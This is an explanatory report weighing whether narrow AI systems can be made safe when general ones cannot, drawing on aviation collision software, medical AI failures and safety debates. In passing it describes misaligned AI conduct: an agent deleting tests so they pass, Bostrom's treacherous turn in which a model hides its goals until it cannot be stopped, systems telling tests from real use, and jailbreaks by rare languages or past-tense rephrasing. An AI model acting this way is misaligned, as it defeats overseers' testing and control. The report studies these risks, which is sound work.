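# Can narrow AI systems be made safe when general ones cannot? The evidence, and the case for safety research on present-day algorithms

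## What narrow, general and safe mean here

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is research that aims to prevent or reduce the harm AI systems do. It covers hiring software that treats one group of applicants worse than another, as well as future systems that might escape human control. Researchers disagree about which systems anyone can make safe. Some hold that engineers can completely describe a program with one well-defined job, test it thoroughly and sometimes prove that it will never do certain things, but that nobody can do this for a system that will attempt almost any task. They tend to conclude that safety research should concentrate on algorithms already in use and on harms that people can measure. Others reply that general systems pose the gravest risks, and that success on a small, well-defined task does not carry over to those systems.

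People on either side of the debate often use the words narrow, general and safe differently, so this section defines them using two real kinds of software as examples.

### A collision warning and an agent

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, is a program on board airliners that warns pilots about other aircraft. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains that the program follows the position and altitude of nearby aircraft that have an active transponder, a radio device that reports where an aircraft is. When another aircraft becomes a possible threat, the crew get a traffic advisory, which is a spoken warning and a symbol on a display. They may not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. If the threat grows, the program issues a resolution advisory,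 an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed, and pilots train to obey it immediately. The program does nothing else, and engineers wrote its rules by hand. Many people would not call it AI, but it has the qualities that admirers of narrow systems have in mind, and researchers have mathematically proved properties of its successor, ACAS X.

By contrast, a user of the kind of AI agent common among programmers and office workers in 2026 types a request in ordinary language. The agent then writes and runs code, browses the web and sends messages, possibly for hours. Nobody could list all its possible inputs and outputs, because the inputs include every web page it might open and the outputs include any program it might write.

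Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by a large international team, define narrow AI as AI for "only one specific task or a few very similar tasks", such as ranking search results or playing chess. They contrast it with general-purpose AI, which can perform a variety of tasks. The definitions used from here on stay close to theirs:

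- A *narrow system* is an AI system built for one bounded task, with a known range of inputs and outputs.
- A *general-purpose system* is an AI system that can do, or that people can adapt to do, a wide range of distinct tasks.

This report adds the words about inputs and outputs to Bengio and colleagues' definition because a tester needs to know what to test.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find that "agent" has no standard definition. The AI company OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while its competitor Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own steps and tool use. In this report, an *agent* is an AI system that acts through tools, software or machines rather than only answering in text. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives an example from investment, where a language model can explain a trading strategy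 and an agent can place the trades. An agent need not be general under this definition. A self-driving car, for example, is an agent with one job. TCAS II is not an agent because it only advises the pilots, who then act.

The two pieces of software also differ in their *operating domain*, the conditions under which a system is designed and approved to run. TCAS II gives no resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground when the aircraft is descending, or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. Wagner describes these limits as a trade-off to reduce nuisance alerts, and FlightGlobal's *Collision inquiry seeks lower altitude threshold for inhibiting alerts* adds the danger of evasive manoeuvres close to the ground. An agent with a web browser, by contrast, works in what Bengio and colleagues call an open-ended domain, where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every possible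 use.

### Breadth, independence and skill

Many systems are broader than the collision warning but narrower than the agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade generality from 0 to 5 in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. A system at level 1 has mastered a single task, such as one game. Level 2 covers a family of closely related tasks, level 3 several domains that call for different abilities, level 4 most human cognitive domains and level 5 all of them. They grade autonomy, the capacity to work without human direction, on a separate scale that also goes up to 5. Their ratings of four well-known systems show how generality and autonomy can differ.

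| System | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 1 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 2 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chatbot with tools | 3 | 3 |

These are two researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the ordering is hard to dispute. The car drives without a human at the wheel, while the chatbot does nothing until someone types, but only the chatbot can translate a letter. Autonomy also depends on how people set a system up. As *How are AI agents used?* points out, users can configure a coding agent to carry out many steps from a single prompt, so its tools alone do not determine how autonomous it is.

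Skill is also separate from generality. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" is a framework for tracking progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches people at almost every cognitive task. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that the framework measures performance as depth and generality as breadth, with autonomy as a third axis. AlphaGo scores very high on depth and very low on breadth, while early chatbots had a little competence at nearly everything. Some proposals for relying on narrow AI similarly separate autonomy, generality and intelligence.

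Generality comes in degrees, so writers draw the line between narrow and general systems in different places. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of an international scientific meeting, treats self-driving cars as narrow and leaves them out of its scope. Bengio and colleagues count models that predict the structure of many classes of molecules as general-purpose, although a layperson might think this job very specialised. They do so because scientists can adapt a model of protein structure to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing new peptides.

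The self-driving car is harder to classify. Its task is bounded, and it can only steer, brake and accelerate. Its sensors always deliver the same kinds of signal, but the car may encounter a mattress in the road, a parade or a child in a costume. This report counts the car as narrow, although a bounded task does not guarantee a bounded set of situations.

### Specification, guarantee and distribution shift

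A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. For example, a microwave oven must never heat while its door is open. "Be helpful to the user" is not a specification, because two honest inspectors could disagree about whether an answer met it.

A *guarantee* is a proved statement that a system meets a specification, with certainty or with a stated probability, under stated assumptions. For example, a website can guarantee to catch any single mistyped digit in a payment card number. Counting from the right, it doubles every second digit, and if the result has two digits, it adds them together. It then adds these values to the remaining digits. For a valid card, the total is always a multiple of 10. Mistyping one digit changes the total by between 1 and 9, because even the doubling step gives each of the ten digits a different value from 0 to 9. The total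 is then no longer a multiple of 10, so the website catches the error. The proof assumes that only one digit is wrong, since two errors can cancel out. The check also accepts a stolen number that is typed correctly.

When certainty isn't possible, a guarantee can come with a probability. If a shopkeeper draws 300 light bulbs at random from a huge delivery and all of them work, either fewer than 1% of the bulbs are dead or something unlikely has happened. If 1% were dead, the chance of all 300 working would be 0.99 to the power of 300, just under 5%.

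If next month's bulbs come from a different factory, the shopkeeper's figure no longer applies, even though the arithmetic behind it is correct. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it handles in use. Distribution shift also affects language models trained to refuse dangerous requests. Bengio and colleagues report that a user can sometimes get past the refusal by writing in a language that is rare in the training data.

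Assumptions can be about people as well as data. TCAS works as designed only with "immediate and correct crew response", according to AeroSafety World (2011), a flight safety magazine. A proof that two aircraft will miss each other if both crews obey does not cover the case where one crew hesitates.

### Four things people call safe

Bengio and colleagues call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. This broad definition is sensible, but people who call a system safe usually have evidence for a more specific claim.

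Calling a system safe may mean that it meets its specification. On 29 January 2025 a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB found that the jet's crew heard a traffic advisory from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, at 448 feet, about 20 seconds before the impact. The jet was too low for TCAS to issue a resolution advisory, which would have told the pilots how to avoid the helicopter. TCAS "worked as designed", Wagner told the board. The inquiry also called it "ineffective", as FlightGlobal reports. Both descriptions are correct, because TCAS met its specification but did not prevent the collision. It would be unfair to blame the program for the accident, and the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) points to failures in airspace design, safety oversight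 and risk management by the aviation regulator and the Army. But the specification could have been better. When investigators simulated the newer ACAS Xa with the altitude floor for resolution advisories at 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%.

A system may also be called safe in the sense that it causes little measured harm in use. The evidence is the rate of injuries or errors per mile driven, flight flown or question answered. Laboratory scores are a poor substitute for this. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong test results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. A low rate of harm is welcome even if no one can explain it, but it was measured under past conditions and can rise when conditions change, which is known as distribution shift.

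Resisting misuse is different because misusers look for inputs that nobody tested. Researchers have got language models to answer harmful requests by rephrasing the requests in the past tense. Narrow systems can also be misused. TCAS II relies on transponder reports, so someone could mislead it by broadcasting false signals, even if its code ran correctly.

Finally, people worry about *misalignment*, which is behaviour by an AI system that goes against what its developers and users intend. A badly chosen objective can cause it. For example, an agent rewarded when software tests pass may learn to delete the tests. An agent may also learn a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training but different behaviour in new cases. Misalignment is hardly a concern for TCAS II, which can apply a bad rule but makes no plans. It is a serious concern for agents, and ordinary testing is a limited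 safeguard. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes a spotless test record weaker evidence of how an agent will behave with real files and money.

### The two claims

The dispute is about two claims. The *safety claim* is that engineers can make narrow systems safe but not general-purpose ones. The *research claim* is that safety research should therefore study present-day systems and their measurable harms.

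How plausible the safety claim is depends on what "safe" means. The claim looks strongest when "safe" means meeting a specification or having a guarantee. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, and Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists "cannot yet provide robust, quantifiable assurances" that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours. But "yet" limits this statement to the current state of the art, and showing that nobody could ever give such assurances would take a different kind of argument.

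The research claim bears on the purpose of AI safety as a field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, observe that many of its researchers and organisations describe their goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems, and so treat bias and privacy as marginal. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered both topics, but the 2026 edition leaves them out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would rather count any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research and judge each effort on its merits. Their definition includes work on present-day harms but does not establish that such work should come first.

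Present-day algorithms are no longer necessarily narrow. A decade ago, the algorithms most people dealt with did things like rank search results, score credit and filter spam. Those are still in use, but Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 at least 700 million people a week were also using leading general-purpose systems, which write prose and code, interpret images and operate computers. They also report that coding agents could by then reliably finish some jobs that would take a programmer about 30 minutes, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. It is harder to say how broad these systems are. ChatGPT-3.5, from 2022, was already at level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. Placing a current model at level 4 would require tests that cover the full breadth of human cognition, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests do not.

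A product with a narrow purpose may run on a general model. For example, a shop can build its customer service chatbot on another company's general-purpose system. The shop wants the chatbot to discuss refunds, but customers can type anything, so the chatbot lacks the known range of inputs that makes a system narrow.

The safety claim and the research claim could each be true without the other. If the safety claim is true, engineers already know how to make narrow systems safe. One could then argue against the research claim, because scarce research effort should go to general systems, where the methods are missing, or to persuading companies not to build them. If the safety claim is false, perhaps because no one can guarantee a self-driving car's safety on open streets, or because someone finds a way to prove limits on what a general agent can do, researchers could still have good reason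 to study present-day systems, which affect people now and are available for experiments. In late 2026 those systems include general-purpose agents, so a researcher could accept the research claim and never work on a narrow system.

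## The argument for working on present-day systems and the objection that narrow safety does not transfer

The research claim, that safety research should study present-day systems and their measurable harms, rests on the four premises listed below. They come from several writers, each of whom defends only some of them.

1. AI systems already in use harm identifiable people. This is an empirical claim.
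2. Researchers can measure those harms. This is also empirical, and the answer differs from one harm to another.
3. Measurements tell researchers whether a fix works. This is empirical too.
4. Research on harms that have not happened yet gets no such feedback. This is partly empirical, because it depends on which experiments are possible.

The conclusion also depends on the value judgement that a good chance of reducing a known harm is worth more than an unknown chance of preventing a much larger one.

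### Harms that people can count

Crawford and Calo argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (*Nature*, 2016) that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from systems already at work in hospitals and courtrooms. They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who thinks the real problem with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". They cited a 2013 study in which Google searches for first names common among black Americans were 25% more likely than searches for names common among white Americans to bring up advertisements for criminal-records searches. They also cited the news organisation ProPublica, which found that black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged by software judges used to estimate the risk of reoffending. Others have challenged ProPublica's conclusions, as Scientific American's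 *AI Is Getting Powerful. But Can Researchers Make It Principled?* points out.

The same article quotes Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, on hypothetical future disasters: "I think we have much worse problems going on today". Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, told the magazine that preventing a catastrophe from a powerful future system was "the primary problem we need to solve". The two disagree about priorities, but Leike's claim does not deny that the present harms are real.

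It is less clear that researchers can measure the harms. Crawford and Calo themselves complained that there were "no agreed methods to assess the sustained effects" of AI systems on populations. Jonathan Stray, who studies recommendation algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that it is hard to know what bad effects these algorithms have. Social media companies release little of the data that outsiders would need to find out. A car crash is much easier to study, because it happens at a known time and investigators can usually trace the cause.

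Researchers can also miss a harm because of the data they use to look for it. Crawford and Calo describe a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well for most patients, but it advised doctors to send home people with asthma, who were at high risk. The hospital automatically sent asthma patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in its records of patients who had gone on to need further care, and the program learned from those records that they were safe. Testing it on more records from the same hospital would have repeated the mistake, so someone had to know how the hospital treated asthma to catch it.

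The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar failure in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight Institute. The health software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. The test records contained that information, but it couldn't help detect sepsis in patients whom nobody had diagnosed yet.

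Both programs were narrow, and both did well on tests. Their failures support the premise that people can tell whether a system works by measuring it, provided they measure it in real use or understand where the data came from. Measurement in use can also show that a system is not worth having. Crawford and Calo cite a study of the algorithms Chicago's police used to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. The study found that the police became more likely to target certain people, but crime did not fall.

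In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue that researchers should test their ideas about safety problems against real failures. They took three problems from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, which classifies accidents by where the technical design went wrong, and looked for real cases of each.

One of the problems was safe exploration, or avoiding harm while a system is still learning. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software did not identify her as a pedestrian, and the operator was distracted by a phone. Uber already had a safeguard against inattentive operators, though the technical description might suggest that it needed one. Managers could review how operators behaved, but "they rarely did so", and the NTSB blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In a 2016 crash in Florida, Tesla's Autopilot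 failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden it but had come to rely on the automation and was not ready to act.

Another problem was scalable oversight, which concerns systems whose work takes too many resources to check often. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to advise on treatment. Privacy laws prevented Watson from using patient records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a very effective new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors rewrote the guidelines for treating lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions.

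A designer who looked only at the technology would have misunderstood the Uber crash, although a few hand-picked cases cannot show how often organisations rather than algorithms cause accidents. The systems in these cases each had one bounded task, so the cases also count against the claim that narrow systems can be made safe, if "safe" means causing little harm in use.

### AI as normal technology

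The premise that speculation gets no feedback is the most contested of the four. Narayanan and Kapoor don't state it in those words, but their essay gives a reason to focus on AI as people actually use it. They see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform an economy and still be a tool people control.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, and people's adoption of those applications. Methods can improve suddenly. Applications improve more slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, because developers have to learn from real use and can only do so as fast as safety allows. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades. Adoption adds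 further delay, because organisations have to change how they work. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give people time to notice harms and respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and further research could settle whether it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold and more observation would do little to reduce it. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss.

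This definition does not show that speculative risks should get less research. Astronomers dealt with the asteroid YR4 by studying it, and if research can settle whether misalignment could be catastrophic, that is a reason to do the research. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want work on AI designs that are less prone to exploit a badly stated goal. They object more strongly to using estimates of the probability of catastrophe to set policy, because forecasters have no similar past events or precise model to base the estimates on.

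AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by forecasters who expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor and rejects their distinction between speculative and other risks. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, a quarter of users put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The probability of nuclear war therefore seems no more objective than that of AI catastrophe. The paper also argues that some present-day harms are speculative by Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition. They want more attention to harms such as the erosion of social trust, but nobody knows whether AI will make trust worse or better.

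The AI Futures Project compares the dispute to one over the new coronavirus, which the economist Tyler Cowen described in early March 2020. Some people extrapolated from the virus's growth and expected a pandemic. Others thought the worst outcomes unlikely, because the world usually doesn't change very fast. The first group was right, though the forecasters admit that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. The comparison also gives some support to research on present-day systems, because the first group extrapolated from counted cases. The equivalent for AI would be a measured trend in some dangerous ability or behaviour, and researchers can only measure that in systems that exist.

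The two groups also disagree about how quickly AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The AI Futures Project replies that general-purpose systems have bypassed these tools. A hospital must buy a sepsis predictor, install it and train its staff, but a doctor can just ask a chatbot. The forecasters cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure how much people use AI. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. These findings can both be right, but the one about doctors matters more for safety because they were using a general system on patients without waiting for their hospitals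 to evaluate it.

### Why nobody can check a general system case by case

Even if all four premises are true, work on present-day systems might be of little use for later ones. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) gives one reason, which is that the safety of a general system is "a qualitatively different class of problem". Bostrom and Yudkowsky do take present-day harms seriously. They begin with an imagined bank whose software rejects black mortgage applicants although nobody has told it their race, possibly by using their past addresses.

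1. Engineers make an ordinary machine safe by imagining what could happen to it and designing for those events. The designers of a nuclear reactor, for example, plan for failing valves.
2. A general system will face situations that nobody imagined. This is the empirical step, and an agent that browses the web already bears it out.
3. Its designers therefore cannot check its behaviour in every situation, and no simple rule describes good behaviour in all of them.
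4. To show that the system is safe, they must verify what it is trying to do.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate the loss of predictability with Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not store a good move for every position, because there are too many positions. If they had chosen the moves themselves, the program would have played no better than they did. So they gave up predicting its moves and relied on those moves tending to lead to a win.

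Deep Blue's designers could not predict its moves, even though it could not play checkers, so designers can lose the ability to predict a system's behaviour long before the system is general. This did not make Deep Blue dangerous, because the rules of chess define a win exactly, a short program can check that every move is legal, and the worst outcome is a lost game. A general system has no equivalent rules. According to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, its designers would need a specification along the lines of "do only things whose consequences don't harm people", and the system would have to work out the consequences. The difficulty comes from open-ended actions and a vague definition of success. These usually accompany generality, but a narrow system such as a self-driving car faces some of the same difficulty on a crowded street.

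The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014) adds that people will have an incentive to use a general system in more and more settings. This makes it hard to write requirements for the system or to design valid tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can do no damage. The same concern appears in work on regulating present-day AI, so the problem does not depend on machines becoming cleverer than people. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) gives generality as one reason why generative AI is a poor target for regulation, and also notes that effective evaluations are difficult to design.

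Narayanan and Kapoor respond by proposing safeguards outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for fraud. They therefore think that work on the model itself will not prevent misuse, and that the main defences should be things like spam filters, secure browsers and staff training. They would use similar protections against misalignment, along with audits, monitoring and limits on what an AI system may access. If these safeguards work, nobody has to specify good behaviour for every situation.

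The AI Futures Project accepts such controls for AI of roughly human ability but expects them to fail against much more capable systems. It compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which secures its computers but also has to find out whether its own staff are working for the enemy. The disagreement is therefore partly about how capable AI will become, which neither side can settle by argument.

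Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that engineers will need different methods to make general AI safe, including ways to inspect a system's design and establish what it is trying to do. They do not claim that safe general AI is impossible. Their argument only partly supports the claim that narrow systems can be made safe when general ones cannot, because it explains why checking case by case fails for general systems but not why every other method must fail.

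### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave a further reason for doubting that safety carries over. He imagined a future in which driverless trucks and military drones cause occasional accidents. The accidents become rarer as engineers make the vehicles smarter, and people conclude, with good statistics to support them, that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then build a more general system and test it in a sandbox, where it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent. When they release it, it turns on them.

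Bostrom calls this the *treacherous turn*. A system behaves cooperatively while it is weak and pursues its own goals once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it. The argument has four premises:

1. Narrow systems have become safer as they have become more capable. This is empirical.
2. Training can produce a system with a goal that its makers did not intend. This is empirical too.
3. If such a system understands its situation, good behaviour will help it to reach its goal while people can still shut it down or change it. This is reasoning about means and ends.
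4. The system can keep up the good behaviour well enough to pass its tests. This is empirical and depends on both the system and the tests.

If all four hold, passing a test tells people very little. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a system has a dangerous flaw, and that a flawed system would misbehave in 1 trial out of 100. As with the shopkeeper's light bulbs, its chance of passing 300 independent trials is just under 5%. After 300 clean trials, the chance that the system is flawed is:

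(0.10 × 0.049) ÷ (0.10 × 0.049 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.005

The tests have reduced the estimated probability of a flaw from 10% to about 0.5%. But if a flawed system always behaves well during tests, it is as certain to pass as a sound one. Its chance of passing is then 1 instead of 0.049, and the probability of a flaw stays at 10% however many more trials we run.

This holds only if the system recognises every test. If it failed to recognise 1 test in 100 and misbehaved whenever it did, the 300 trials would be as informative as before. So it matters how reliably models recognise tests, which researchers can measure.

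One version of the treacherous turn requires no deception at first. Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. Initially it can do this only by giving useful answers and earning money, so it does. Later it becomes capable enough to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which serves its goal better. The earlier tests were accurate, but the system did not yet have the harmful option. This is a kind of distribution shift in which the system's own abilities change.

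Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI systems have to earn trust in stages. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions. This is a good answer to the worry about machines that take orders too literally, but it does not address the treacherous turn, in which the robot behaves well at every stage until the last.

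They also accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but regard this as an engineering problem because developers can examine a model's internal workings and advances in AI also make deception easier to detect. Calling it an engineering problem does not settle whether detection will keep pace, which is an open empirical question. The AI Futures Project also doubts that companies will introduce AI in careful stages. It cites an untested update to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, after which Grok soon began calling itself "MechaHitler". Users noticed that failure at once, so it is evidence of carelessness but not of a treacherous turn.

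None of this casts doubt on the safety record of narrow systems such as TCAS, which makes no plans. Bostrom's objection applies when people treat their record as evidence about general systems.

### Studying today's models for the sake of later ones

Some researchers agree that the gravest risks come from future general systems but still study present-day models, because they expect future systems to resemble current ones. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this approach *prosaic alignment*. *What is prosaic alignment?* explains that the approach assumes developers will reach AGI by scaling up existing techniques, without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. If so, researchers can test proposed safety methods on the models they already have.

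*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* suggests that, because today's models already outperform people in some domains, researchers could use them to create and study a small version of the problem of supervising a system that outperforms people at everything. "Narrowly" describes where a model exceeds human ability, and the model itself may be general.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the case for experiments in much the same terms as the advocates of measurable harms. The company argues that science needs constant contact with what it studies, and that people who work from theory alone may fixate on problems that never arise or miss large ones that do. But it draws a different conclusion about which systems to study. It wants safety research on the most capable models for several reasons:

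- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
- Researchers need to see how a safety method changes as models grow.
- If large models are dangerous, researchers will need large models to prove it.

Anthropic benefits from this conclusion because it develops and sells such models. The company acknowledges that this kind of safety work could speed up the release of dangerous technology, and that its work on AI development may bias its view of how fast AI will progress.

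Anthropic also warns that fixes for today's problems may not work for future ones, since some problems may arise only when a system can understand its place in the world and deceive people. It describes a range of scenarios, from optimistic ones in which existing techniques are nearly enough to pessimistic ones in which nobody can control a system more capable than people. A pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. Bostrom makes a similar point, though Anthropic's own research depends on experiments with current models.

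Critics dispute the assumption that later systems will resemble today's. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that studying the algorithms inside language models need not reveal how an AGI would think, and that an AGI need not share these models' limitations. *Foom & Doom 2* finds it implausible that the apparent niceness of today's language models hides a plan to deceive people, but accepts a theoretical argument that such scheming should be expected by default. It concludes that both can be right, because the argument concerns an AI more like MuZero, a program that learned games by trial and error and planned its moves, than like a language model.

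Prosaic alignment therefore depends on an empirical prediction about how developers will build future AI. Nobody can confirm that prediction yet, but researchers can test a weaker version by checking whether a safety method that works on one model still works on a larger one or on a different task. The premise that speculation gets no feedback is too strong, because experiments on current models can give some feedback about future risks. That feedback becomes less reliable the more future systems differ from current ones.

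Because of this overlap, Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers who study social harms, such as bias and loss of privacy, to work more closely with those who study catastrophic ones. They argue that the boundaries of a field affect what its members read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult. The two groups also share some technical problems. On some definitions, whether a program discriminates depends on how it reaches its answers, so auditors cannot tell from the answers alone. Researchers looking for deception have the same difficulty. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could help with both, and the bank in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example would need it too.

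### Acting before anyone has measured the harm

Governments face a similar choice about whether to wait for evidence. *Radical Optionality*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that they cannot wait until AI transforms society, because institutions able to govern it take years to build. The paper assumes that such AI is a real possibility within ten years. It acknowledges deep uncertainty about the risks, which makes delay tempting, but points out that delay is risky too. The AI Futures Project gives examples of problems that would have been easier to deal with earlier, such as antibiotic resistance. These examples were chosen with hindsight, and they leave out cases where people spent money preparing for dangers that never came.

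Narayanan and Kapoor give the opposing case in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They think precaution needs a stronger justification when a government restricts people over harm that has not occurred, though they don't rule it out. The justification should be stronger still if the burden falls on people who did not cause the harm, or if the government bypasses normal democratic procedures. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it might help criminals. Encryption later became the basis of online banking.

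Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, whether or not the attackers use AI. Their proposals include better screening of synthetic biology orders and help for schools and hospitals to find weaknesses in their computer systems. These measures also prepare for harm that may never happen, so Narayanan and Kapoor do not always require measured harm before acting. They are willing to act early when the action is useful in any case and restricts few people.

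Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that their argument about slow adoption does not apply to misuse. A hospital may take years to adopt a new AI system, but a criminal can use it to attack the hospital as soon as it is available. The first measurements of this kind of harm may come from the victims. Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project both support incident-reporting requirements, which would at least make those measurements available to everyone else.

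## Surveys of what safety researchers study and what the public worries about

People who want more research on present-day systems often complain that the field of AI safety neglects those systems, and that talk of distant catastrophes crowds out concern for harms happening now. Researchers have tested the first complaint mainly by counting papers, and the second by running experiments with members of the public.

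### What safety papers are about

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed research published up to 1 November 2023. They searched two large indexes of academic work for papers whose title, abstract or keywords included a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for some stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "train". This produced 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added 117. They read the abstracts and then the full texts, dropping papers that were not mainly about AI, that did not give a clear need for safe AI as a motive, or whose results applied only to one narrow field, which left 383 papers.

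They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group covered noise and outliers, such as corrupted images or wrongly labelled training data. The next largest covered a lack of monitoring, which includes work on explaining how a model reaches its answers. The smallest covered undesirable behaviour, such as agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards. It also included the few papers that directly discuss existential risk, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

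Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research is much broader than existential risk and resembles ordinary safety engineering. That is true of the papers they found, but their search made that result likely. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, so searching for it brings in many papers on noisy data. Their last exclusion rule, however, may have removed work on a single narrow system, such as a proof about one aircraft controller.

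Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a stricter definition of safety and a much larger collection of papers. They had a language model classify 69,290 papers, accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, from their titles and abstracts. To count as safety, a paper had to be about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems. Work on the reliability of narrow models went into a separate class. They found 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

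Three topics made up 72% of the safety papers. Interpretability accounted for 35%, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) for 19%, and training models to behave as intended for 18%. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about topics that Silva and Oduro count as catastrophic risk. Of those, 14 were about scheming and deception, 11 were about testing for dangerous capabilities, two were about controlling untrustworthy models, and one was about biological risk.

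These figures are hard to reconcile with either the criticism that the field is preoccupied with doomsday or the defense that its researchers work on the gravest risks. But 1.3% is a low estimate, because a researcher may study interpretability in order to catch a deceptive model one day. Adding the papers on scalable oversight and the theory of agents would bring the total to 178, or about 8%.

Most of the remaining papers can't be counted as work on present harms either. Only 11.3% of the safety abstracts had even one sentence mentioning harm to people or social groups, and 37% described no harm at all. Safety abstracts that did describe a problem tended to focus on what a model does, using words like "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak". Silva and Oduro, whose own concern is racism against Black people, found that eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and none named Black communities.

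The kinds of evidence in the two fields differ as well.

| Share of papers | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Study people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Most safety researchers run experiments on models that exist, not imaginary ones. The complaint that they neglect present-day systems is much closer to the truth when it is about how those systems affect people once they are in use. The table supports a similar criticism of ethics researchers, because fewer than one in twenty of their papers draws on a deployed system. Studying deployed systems matters because a tool can do well in tests and badly in use, as Epic's sepsis tool did in hospitals.

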